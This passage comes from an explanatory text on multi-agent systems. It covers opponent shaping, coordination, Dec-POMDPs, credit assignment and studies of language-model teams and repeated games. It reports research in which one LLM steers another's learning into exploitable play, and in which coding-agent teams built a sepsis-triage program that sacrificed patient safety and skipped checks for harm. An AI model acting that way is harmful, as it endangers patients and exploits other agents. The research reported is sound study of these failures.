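Those attackers faced an opponent that had stopped learning. If the opponent is still learning, an agent can try to influence what it learns, as the row player did by choosing Up. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"). An ordinary learner changes its strategy in ways that would raise its payoff if the opponent stayed the same. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the payoff it would get after the opponent's next learning step.

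In the Up–Down game, let p be the probability that the row player chooses Up and q the probability that the column player chooses Right. The row player's expected payoff is 2 + 2q − p. An ordinary learner treats q as fixed, so it lowers p until it always plays Down.

The column player's payoff rises with q at a rate of 3p − 1, so if it learns with step size η, it moves from q to q + η(3p − 1). Putting the new value into the row player's payoff gives

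2 + 2q + 2η(3p − 1) − p

This rises with p at a rate of 6η − 1. If the column player learns fast enough, with η above 1/6, the row player does better by raising p, because it loses less by playing Up than it gains by teaching the column player to play Right.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned to cooperate as long as the other did, while ordinary learners ended up defecting. But LOLA accounts for only one step of its opponent's learning, and it needs to know or estimate how the opponent learns. Model-free opponent shaping, a method from 2022, doesn't need this information. An agent using it treats the opponent's entire course of learning as one long game, plays that game many times, and learns by trial and error which behaviour leads the opponent to act in ways that increase the agent's own reward.

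*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adapted opponent shaping to language models by putting a summary of past play in the prompt. Through interaction alone, the shaping agent influenced what another model learned as that model updated its weights. In the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken, it led the other model into play that the shaper could exploit. In the stag hunt, it led both to the better equilibrium. A shaper has fewer ways to influence a deployed model with fixed weights, though that model may still adapt to what it has read earlier in the same conversation.

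## Teams of agents with a shared goal

Agents that all receive the same payoff have no reason to exploit one another, but they can still fail. The two drivers in the first section crash if they pick different sides of the road, and the two warehouse robots in the previous section kept choosing the same aisle. Each agent has to coordinate with the others without seeing their choices, often while knowing only part of what the team knows. Even when one designer writes the rules for the whole team, finding the best rules can be harder than finding a Nash equilibrium.

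### Splitting up a problem

Shoham and Leyton-Brown start with three sensors that cover overlapping areas. The sensors must use different radio frequencies, and no central computer can assign them. If the frequencies are colours, the task is to colour three connected points so that no two match. This is a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables X₁, …, Xₙ, a set Dᵢ of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can occur together. In the distributed version, a separate agent controls each variable and exchanges messages with its neighbours, the agents it shares a constraint with.

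The simplest method is filtering. Each agent tells its neighbours which values it still has, and deletes any value of its own that conflicts with all the remaining values of at least one neighbour. The agents repeat this until nothing changes. Whether it works depends on the colours they start with.

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Result of filtering | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red, blue | red, blue, green | red, blue, green in that order | One solution |
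| red | red, blue | red, blue | A sensor runs out of colours | No solution |
| red, blue | red, blue | red, blue | Nothing deleted | No solution |
| red, blue, green | red, blue, green | red, blue, green | Nothing deleted | Six solutions |

Filtering fails in the last two rows. Three sensors with two colours have no solution, but filtering doesn't detect this because it compares only two sensors at a time, and any two can differ.

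The sensors can detect the problem by telling each other which combinations are impossible. In the third row, sensor 1 has no colour left if sensor 2 is red and sensor 3 is blue, or the other way round, so it announces that both combinations are forbidden. Sensor 2 can then rule out blue for sensor 3, because sensor 2 couldn't also be blue, and sensor 1's announcement means it couldn't be red. It rules out red in the same way, which leaves sensor 3 with no colours and proves that there is no solution. This method always reaches the right answer eventually, but the list of forbidden combinations can become too long to manage.

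Asynchronous backtracking, a more practical method, ranks the agents. Each agent picks a tentative value and tells its lower-ranked neighbours, which adapt. In the third row, sensor 1 picks red and sensor 2 picks blue, which leaves sensor 3 with no colour. It tells sensor 2, the lower-ranked of the two, that red and blue together don't work. Sensor 2 has no alternative, so it tells sensor 1 that red is impossible. Sensor 1 tries blue, the same thing happens, and the search ends without a solution. The ranking matters because agents of equal rank can keep changing values in response to each other forever. For example, the three sensors in the fourth row can all start on red, switch to green, then to blue, and never settle, much like the warehouse robots.

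### Common knowledge

These methods assume that messages may be late but always arrive. The coordinated-attack problem shows what can go wrong when messages can be lost. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

Suppose general 1 sends the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. General 2 now knows the plan, but general 1 doesn't know that, so general 2 sends a confirmation. General 2 then doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so general 1 has to confirm it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds only one more of these levels, so no finite number of messages can make the plan common knowledge.

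More confirmations can't solve this. Suppose the generals have a plan under which neither ever attacks alone, and consider the case with the fewest delivered messages in which both attack. If the last of those messages had been lost, its sender couldn't have known and would still have attacked. The other general would have attacked too, since the plan never lets one attack alone. Both would then have attacked with one fewer message delivered, which contradicts the assumption that this case had the fewest. The fewest must therefore be zero, so if the generals ever attack under such a plan, they also attack when no message gets through. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved more generally in a 1990 paper that unreliable messages can't create common knowledge.

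Real systems are designed to coordinate with high probability. If each messenger gets through nine times in ten and general 1 sends three with the same message before attacking, he attacks alone only once in a thousand times. Public events avoid the problem entirely. The couple could use a coin to choose a film because each could see the coin and see the other looking at it. A shared file or forum can do the same for software agents, but only if each agent knows that the others read it.

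### Acting on partial information

The standard model of a team whose members see different things is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It takes the states Q, agents N, action profiles A and transition probabilities P of a stochastic game, and adds:

- a single reward r(q, a) for the whole team;
- a set Oᵢ of possible observations for each agent i;
- the probability Z(o | a, q′) that the agents receive observations o = (o₁, …, oₙ) when action profile a leads to state q′.

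Each agent's policy specifies an action for every sequence of observations the agent itself might make. The team's task is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward over T steps.

The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose two robots each have three possible actions and see one of two things after every step. Over three steps, each robot needs instructions for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, so it has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies, and the pair has about 4.8 million combinations. A fourth step raises the number of situations to 15 and the combinations to about 200 trillion.

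Algorithms can skip many of the possible joint plans, but there is a limit to how much this helps. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that the planning problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The hardest problems in this class provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas the hardness results for Nash equilibrium rest on an unproved assumption. The two-agent result holds even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the exact state.

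A single agent with a partial view only needs to track how likely each state is. An agent in a team has a harder problem, because it also has to consider what its partners may have seen and what they will do as a result. If the agents could share every observation instantly and freely, they would in effect be one agent. The problem also becomes easier if they hardly affect each other. Goldman and Zilberstein proved in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004) that its complexity drops to NP-complete when each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state and its own observations, and the observations together reveal the whole state.

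### Learning from a shared reward

Since exact solutions are impractical for most teams, researchers usually train the agents by trial and error. A shared reward makes this difficult because it doesn't show which agent earned it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose two robots lift a heavy apple while a third wanders, and all three receive a reward of 1. An ordinary learning rule will encourage the third robot to wander.

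One solution is to reward each robot with the difference it made:

Dᵢ = r(q, a) − r(q, (idle, a₋ᵢ))

The second term is what the team would have earned if robot i had done nothing. Each lifter gets 1 − 0 = 1, and the wanderer gets 1 − 1 = 0. A flaw in the method is that if all three robots lift an apple that needs only two, each gets 0, because the other two could have lifted the apple without its help.

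In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a related method, called COMA, which compares the action an agent took with the average of what it might have done:

Aᵢ = Q(q, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) · Q(q, (b, a₋ᵢ))

Here πᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i chooses action b, and Q is the team's expected total reward. If a lifter chooses to lift with probability 0.5, its credit for lifting is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

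Calculating Q requires the true state and every agent's actions, which designers can observe in a simulator but robots can't observe in the field. In centralised training with decentralised execution, a central program with access to all of this information evaluates the agents during training, while each agent's policy uses only its own observations. After training, the designers remove the central program and the agents act without it.

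Another approach, value decomposition, trains each agent's own Qᵢ so that the values sum to the team's. The agents then maximize the total by each picking the action with its highest Qᵢ. This fails when an agent's best action depends on its partner's. In the drivers' game, matching choices earn a reward of 1 and others earn 0. The best-fitting sum is 0.5 for all four combinations, so neither driver has a reason to prefer left or right. A later method, QMIX, can combine the agents' values with any function that rises with each of them. It can't represent the drivers' game either, because which side is better depends entirely on the other driver's choice.

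### Partners who have never met

Agents that train together often develop conventions that only they understand. This is a problem in zero-shot coordination, where agents from separate training runs have to work together at their first meeting. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated it in 2020 with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both get its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine. When agents from separate runs meet, the chance that they have settled on the same lever is only 1 in 9, so their average payoff is about 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which they can do without having trained together because it is the only one that stands out.

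Other-play randomly relabels interchangeable options during training to find choices that partners can coordinate on. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" will usually fail to match its partner, so it learns to pull the tenth lever, which is not interchangeable with the others. The method is a way to calculate the focal points that Schelling found in people.

In the card game Hanabi, the card colours are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues found that pairs of agents trained together scored about 24 out of 25, but agents from separate training runs scored only about 2.5 with each other. Other-play raised the score between separately trained agents to about 15, and to about 22 when the agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable. A record score in Hanabi, like the one Sokota and colleagues reported in 2025, is therefore weak evidence of how well a program would play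 with an unfamiliar partner.

Agents may also have to work with people they have never trained with. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues found that in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, agents trained by self-play did worse with human partners than agents trained with a model that imitated human play. Language-model agents have an advantage in working with people because they can explain their plans in plain language and have learned many human conventions from text.

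### One agent or several?

In principle, a single agent that sees everything the team sees can do anything the team can do. If a team does better with the same computing budget, the advantage has to come from something such as working in parallel, giving each agent a smaller job to focus on, or making several independent attempts.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

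- independent agents, whose answers a program simply joined together;
- centralised teams, in which a manager directed the others;
- decentralised teams, in which all the agents discussed the task;
- hybrids, with a manager and some direct discussion.

They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every design the same tools and instructions. The table shows how much performance on each kind of task rose or fell relative to the single agent, averaged over the models.

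| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all tasks and designs, the average change was −0.3 per cent. A plausible explanation for the extremes is that financial analysis can be divided among agents, while crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations, and a manager could combine the results. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object, while the teams assigned agents to unnecessary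 research and stock-taking.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. The exact figure is uncertain, however, because they calculated it from an estimated effect of team size that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The interaction behind the rule is also no longer statistically significant once they allow for having only six benchmarks. The rule did not hold on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded well over 45 per cent of the time and discussion still helped slightly.

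The budgets may not have been fully equal either. Every design had the same average reasoning budget, 4,800 tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). Yet the single agent had five times as many successes per thousand tokens as the hybrid teams, even though their success rates were almost the same (46.6 per cent for the single agent and 45.2 for the teams). The teams must have used many tokens that the budget didn't cover, so a strictly equal comparison would probably have favoured the single agent more.

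The independent teams were also a weak version of the idea, because nothing compared their answers. A simple alternative is to have one model answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports that this method consistently beat teams designed by automated methods, often at less than a tenth of the cost. With GPT-5, the method also beat the most sophisticated teams built from the older GPT-4o while using less than half as many tokens.

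Other comparisons had similar results. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025), teams used 4 to 220 times as many input tokens as single agents, and their lead in accuracy shrank as the models improved. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that adding copies of the same model improved performance at first and then reduced it, while token use grew with the square of the number of copies. A single agent can also get some of the benefits of specialists from a library of written skills. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), this comes close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens, until the library has too many similar skills for the agent to choose reliably.

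Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that a team of agents found more software security flaws than agents working independently. The team's 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. They all ran on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, received the same instructions, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

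The team found about 10 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about 3, but the two groups weren't searching the same code. About half the flaws the team found were outside the core directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable for the tokens they used. The team's advantage may therefore have come mostly from its freedom to choose where to look, and the experiment didn't include independent agents with the same freedom. Some of the advantage may have come from cooperation, since its agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. The team also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found.

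On this evidence, a team is most likely to beat a single agent with the same budget when the work splits into parts that need little discussion and a single agent does poorly at the whole task. Even a team that finds no more per token can finish much sooner. One agent is usually better for a short series of dependent steps, and any team should beat repeated attempts by a single model before someone pays for it.

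### How language-model teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 1,600 records of teams at work in seven popular software frameworks. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the results. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the rates are out of date. Some of the failures, such as repeating a finished step, can also happen to an agent working alone, so the records don't show how many a single agent would have avoided.

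Newer models coordinate better, but sometimes by working separately. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Groups of 80 agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but most were never merged, often because they conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but the typical agent worked almost entirely in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and every version of the game was bad.

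Agents can also fail to pool what they know. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All of them know the same three strengths of candidate A, and each knows a different strength of candidate B. To each agent, A seems ahead by three to one, but B is ahead by four to three once they combine what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often choose the wrong option because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

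Anthropic ran 400 such decisions per model with groups of four agents. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85 per cent of cases, compared with only 17 to 36 per cent for groups running the other models. Four agents voting by coin toss would do so in 31 per cent. In theory, agents that share a goal and communicate freely do as well as one agent that sees everything, but most of these groups did far worse.

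Discussion can lead agents to abandon correct answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting question on which a minority of agents had the right answer but gave it up after the others criticized it. On another question, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned weak evidence from the earlier ones into a confident forecast. These are single cases, but they suggest why adding reviewers doesn't always help.

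A team can also neglect a problem that any of its members would have dealt with when working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one coding agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs 4,000 dollars, discharging one costs 500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was required to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of at most 1,000 dollars per patient.

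The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Meeting both goals was impossible, because catching 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and a limit of $1,000 allows treatment for only 14 patients. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or even from how the team behaved on another task.

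Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it harmed patients, or to try to fix it when they did. Statistically, these three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap on the sepsis task. This doesn't prove that they caused the gap. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour also had access to the outcome of each run. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

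The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Like the ranking of the three sensors, this settles in advance which agent has to act. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap on the sepsis task.

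## Cooperation between self-interested agents

Agents with separate owners have no common manager who can put one of them in charge. In the congestion game from the first section, both users run D, the defective version, and each wait 3 milliseconds, although they would wait only 1 if both ran C. If the same two users play repeatedly, each can base its next choice on what the other has done, which can make running C worthwhile.

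### Repeating the congestion game

Suppose the users play every round with no known end, see each other's choices afterwards, and have a discount factor of γ. Both follow a strategy known as grim trigger: run C until the other user runs D, then run D forever. Each gets −1 in every round, which is worth −1/(1 − γ) in total. A user that switches to D gets 0 once and then −3 in every later round, because D is the best reply to D. That is worth −3γ/(1 − γ). Neither user gains by switching if

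−1/(1 − γ) ≥ −3γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/3. With the general payoffs from the first section, the discount factor must be at least (c − a)/(c − d).

The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round. Two agents who care about the future as much as the present can therefore sustain cooperation even if the chance of another round is only one in three each time.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that starts with C and then copies the other user's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, each D shortens a user's own delay by 1 millisecond now and lengthens it by 3 in the next round, so C is the better choice if 3γ ≥ 1. Grim trigger has the same threshold, but its threat is more credible. Once both users expect D forever, D is each one's best choice, so a grim-trigger user does best by carrying out its threat. A user who faces tit-for-tat with γ above 1/3 does better with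 C even straight after the other has run D, because retaliating would shorten its delay by 1 millisecond now but lengthen it by 3 a round later. When γ is above 1/3, tit-for-tat against itself is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not subgame-perfect.

### When the last round is known

If both users know that they will play exactly ten rounds, both run D in round 10 because there are no later rounds to affect. Nothing they do in round 9 can change that, so they run D in round 9 as well, and the same reasoning carries back to round 1. This is the backward induction used in the centipede game, and it predicts human behaviour just as poorly here. Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that people often cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas of known length, especially in the early rounds.

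There are two possible explanations for cooperation when the number of rounds is known. The first is that people may settle for a nearly optimal result. If two grim-trigger users play 100 rounds, the most either can gain by deviating is 1 millisecond in the last round, or an average of 0.01 milliseconds per round. The second is that the players may be unable to count that far. A program for tit-for-tat needs only two internal states, one for each choice it might copy. If both programs must have fewer states than there are rounds, neither can count to the last round and defect only then. Tit-for-tat against itself is then an equilibrium. Modern software can easily count to 100, so this second explanation suits people better than programs. Experimenters who want to leave room for cooperation usually end the game after a random number of rounds.

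### The folk theorem

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are two of infinitely many equilibrium strategies. The folk theorem, which game theorists knew informally before anyone published it, describes the payoffs that all these equilibria can produce. It relies on a player's minmax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible:

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

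In the congestion game this is −3 for each user, since a user facing D can always run D too. For a game repeated forever, in which players care about their long-run average payoff, the theorem has two parts:

- In every Nash equilibrium, each player i averages at least vᵢ.
- Take any weighted average of the cells in the payoff table, with weights that are fractions of whole numbers. If it gives every player i at least vᵢ, some Nash equilibrium produces exactly those average payoffs.

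The first part holds because a player can give its best response in every round, which earns at least vᵢ on average. For the second, the players repeat a fixed cycle of cells that matches the weights, and if one player departs from the cycle, the others hold that player to its minmax value forever. Similar theorems cover subgame-perfect equilibria and, if the discount factor is high enough, discounted payoffs.

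The theorem allows very lopsided equilibria. If the users alternate between (C, C) and (C, D), user 1 averages −2.5 and user 2 averages −0.5. User 2 exploits user 1 every second round, but user 1 accepts this because the alternative is −3 in every round. Both users running D in every round is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore rules out very little, and it does not explain how the players would come to expect the same cycle. Repetition turns a dilemma with one bad equilibrium into a problem of choosing among many equilibria, like the couple's choice of film. Rival sellers can use the same threats to keep prices high, which the next section covers.

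### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a 200-round prisoner's dilemma, to find out which strategies do well in practice. Each of the 14 entries played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, earned the highest total score. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with games of random length. It drew 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again.

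Tit-for-tat can never beat its opponent in a single match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won on total points by getting most of the other programs to cooperate. Axelrod credited its success to four properties: it was never the first to defect, it retaliated at once, it forgave at once, and opponents could easily work out what it was doing.

However, the results depended on which other programs competed. Axelrod calculated that a more lenient program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. Someone entered it in the second, and it finished 24th because other programs exploited its leniency.

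Tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes. If user 1 runs D by accident, user 2 copies it in the next round, while user 1 copies user 2's earlier C. The two then take turns running D until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both running D. However rare the mistakes are, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend a quarter of their rounds in each cell of the table. Their average delay is 2 milliseconds, the same as if both tossed coins to choose. Grim trigger does even worse, since a single mistake ends cooperation for good.

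A more generous version forgives some defections at random. If two players use it, each making a mistake 1 per cent of the time and forgiving 10 per cent of defections, both play C in about 84 per cent of rounds. But if a player forgives a share g of defections, an opponent who plays D loses only 3(1 − g) on average in the next round, so a patient opponent gains by always playing D once g is above 2/3.

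Another remedy, called Pavlov or win-stay-lose-shift, is to cooperate if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defect otherwise. If both players use it, they both defect once after a mistake and then cooperate again. Its weakness is that it cooperates every other round against an opponent that always defects.

### Public goods and shared resources

With more than two players, the standard social dilemma is the public-goods game. Each of n players has one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a pool. Contributions are worth r times as much in the pool, and all players share the pool equally, whether or not they contributed. If cᵢ is 1 when player i contributes and 0 otherwise, the payoff is

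uᵢ = 1 − cᵢ + (r/n) · Σⱼ cⱼ

This is a social dilemma whenever r is more than 1 but less than n. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models, uses three players and r = 1.5.

| Number of others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose three players each have one unit to keep or contribute to a shared pot, which is multiplied by r = 1.5 and divided equally among them. A player gets 0.5 more by keeping the unit, whatever the others do, yet everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and only 1 if nobody does. If the game is repeated indefinitely, grim trigger, in which players contribute until someone doesn't and then never contribute again, can sustain contributions. This requires a discount factor (the weight players put on the next round's payoff relative to the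 current one's) of at least (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1) = 1/2, where 2 is the payoff to a player who keeps the unit while the others contribute. With ten players and the same r, the threshold rises to about 0.63.

Mistakes also do more damage in a larger group. If ten players each accidentally fail to contribute 1 per cent of the time, someone fails about once every ten rounds, and under grim trigger that ends cooperation. Even under milder strategies, a player who stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts all the others.

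When agents share a resource that regrows, they are playing a stochastic game, because the state of the resource carries over from one round to the next. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes, and whatever they leave at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. They can take 10 tonnes each every month forever, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tonnes and the third with 40, which is less than the 60 they want. They empty it that month, after catching 32 tonnes each in total. Had they kept to 10 tonnes a month, each would have caught 120 tonnes in a year.

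One agent can still gain by overfishing. If it takes 20 tonnes while the others take 10 each, the next month starts with 80 tonnes, and the group must cut its catch by 20 tonnes to restore the lake. If they share the cut equally, each agent gives up 4 tonnes. The greedy agent is then 6 tonnes ahead, and the other four have lost 16 tonnes between them.

### Cooperation as something to learn

In these games, cooperating is a single labelled action, but in a robot's environment it is a pattern of behaviour that the robot has to learn. To capture this, Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma in 2017, a stochastic game whose policies the researcher sorts into cooperative and defecting ones. The average payoffs when agents following these policies play each other form a two-by-two table. With the letters used for the prisoner's dilemma, the table must satisfy a > d, a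 > b and 2a > b + c. Agents must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (c > a) or fear of being the only cooperator (d > b).

In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that put the other out of play for a while. Firing earned no reward. Agents that learned where apples were plentiful mostly left each other alone, while those that learned where apples were scarce fired often. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive. In a second game, Wolfpack, two predators earned more if both were near the prey when one caught it, and larger networks led to more cooperation. Leibo and colleagues suggested that larger networks help agents learn the more complicated behaviour, which was aiming the beam in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

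Melting Pot (Leibo et al., 2021) tested whether such learning carries over to unfamiliar agents. Researchers trained a group of agents in one of about twenty games, then placed some of them among new agents whose behaviour was fixed. This test was the mixed-motive counterpart of zero-shot coordination. In 2024, the Concordia competition applied the same idea to language models, using dilemmas that the agents had to work through in conversation.

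### Language models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play 1,224 games of ten rounds each. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now very old. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. The models were told how many rounds there would be.

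GPT-4 behaved like grim trigger. It cooperated with a copy of itself in all ten rounds, and each earned 80 points. Against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, it cooperated once and then defected nine times. This earned it 90 points, since the program never retaliated. Against its copy, GPT-4 could have earned 2 more points at no risk by defecting in the last round. It played much the same way when the experimenters varied the chance of another round, so it probably wasn't calculating when grim trigger is worth playing.

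The same study included a version of the couple's game, with 10 points for the player who got their favourite option and 7 for the other. People who play it repeatedly often take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite against a program that alternated, so the two matched half the time. It could predict the alternation from round 5, but it began to take turns only when Akata and colleagues had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In games with 195 people, prompting GPT-4 this way clearly raised coordination in the couple's game and slightly raised joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

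Other early results were more favorable. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025), models played in a tournament against 240 classical strategies and did about as well as the best of those strategies.

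Newer models cooperate much less in one-off games than in repeated ones. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the prisoner's dilemma, the public-goods game and two other dilemmas, and told each model to maximise its own points. In single rounds, all but the older GPT-4o almost always defected. The average payoff was 0.07, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). It rose to 0.59 when each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, and reached 0.99 in a simulated population where higher-earning models gradually replaced the rest. Contracts or mediators also increased cooperation, as the section on designing rules describes.

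Changing the chance of another round to 70 or 90 per cent hardly affected the models' play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Theory predicts this, because with that game's payoffs grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever the chance is at least 50 per cent. A test below 50 per cent, where grim trigger fails, would have revealed more.

### Recognising the game, and the effect of wording

The prisoner's dilemma appears so often in books and articles that a model could repeat a remembered answer, such as "defect once, tit-for-tat if repeated", without working anything out. Researchers have tried several controls:

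- Akata and colleagues labelled the options with neutral letters, changed the letters and the order of the options, and replaced points with dollars or coins. They also added cover stories. GPT-4 stayed unforgiving in nearly every version, although it cooperated more in two of those that used coins.
- Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described the repeated game without the language that usually accompanies it.
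- Singh had opponents switch strategy in the middle of a game, and the models adjusted within a few rounds.
- Tewolde and colleagues added less famous games, and the newer models defected in single rounds of those too.

A model may still recognise a relabelled game from its payoffs. Singh's test is better evidence against pure recall, since a fixed script wouldn't adapt to a change of opponent. Familiarity may still explain some of the cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues' models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, which the researchers suspect is because the game is simple or appears often in training data. In the public-goods game, several of the same models often defected in the first round, even when they knew the game would probably continue.

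A change of wording can also alter the game itself. In Akata and colleagues' 2023 preprint, GPT-4 returned to cooperation in round 3 after the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. This is sensible, for the same reason that generous tit-for-tat does well when moves can go wrong. Switching from points to coins doesn't change the game, so any effect it has is a flaw, like the bluffing rates in Kuhn poker that varied with the language of the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues' instruction to maximise points is also a choice of wording, and a model told to be fair might defect less often. A developer therefore can't assume that a result found under one prompt will hold under another.

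### Language models in groups

Reasoning before acting can make a model less cooperative in a group. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without built-in reasoning in a public-goods game and other economic games. In the public-goods game, GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time and the reasoning model o1 only 20 per cent. Reasoning models were also less willing to punish free-riders. Withholding contributions and declining to punish both maximise a player's own payoff in a single round. In repeated play, however, groups with more reasoning models earned less, leaving the reasoning models themselves poorer, so their behaviour failed even by selfish standards.

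The non-reasoning models in Tewolde and colleagues' tests also defected in single rounds, so the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models seems to have narrowed since then. The researchers speculate that developers now train all their models on text from reasoning models.

The lake with five fishers comes from GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. The agents chose their catches privately and then discussed the results. Most of the 15 models tested emptied the lake within the simulated year, and the best sustained its resources in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. Piatti and colleagues concluded that the agents failed mainly because they did not work out the long-term effects of their catches. This is a different fault from greed, and better reasoning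 should reduce it.

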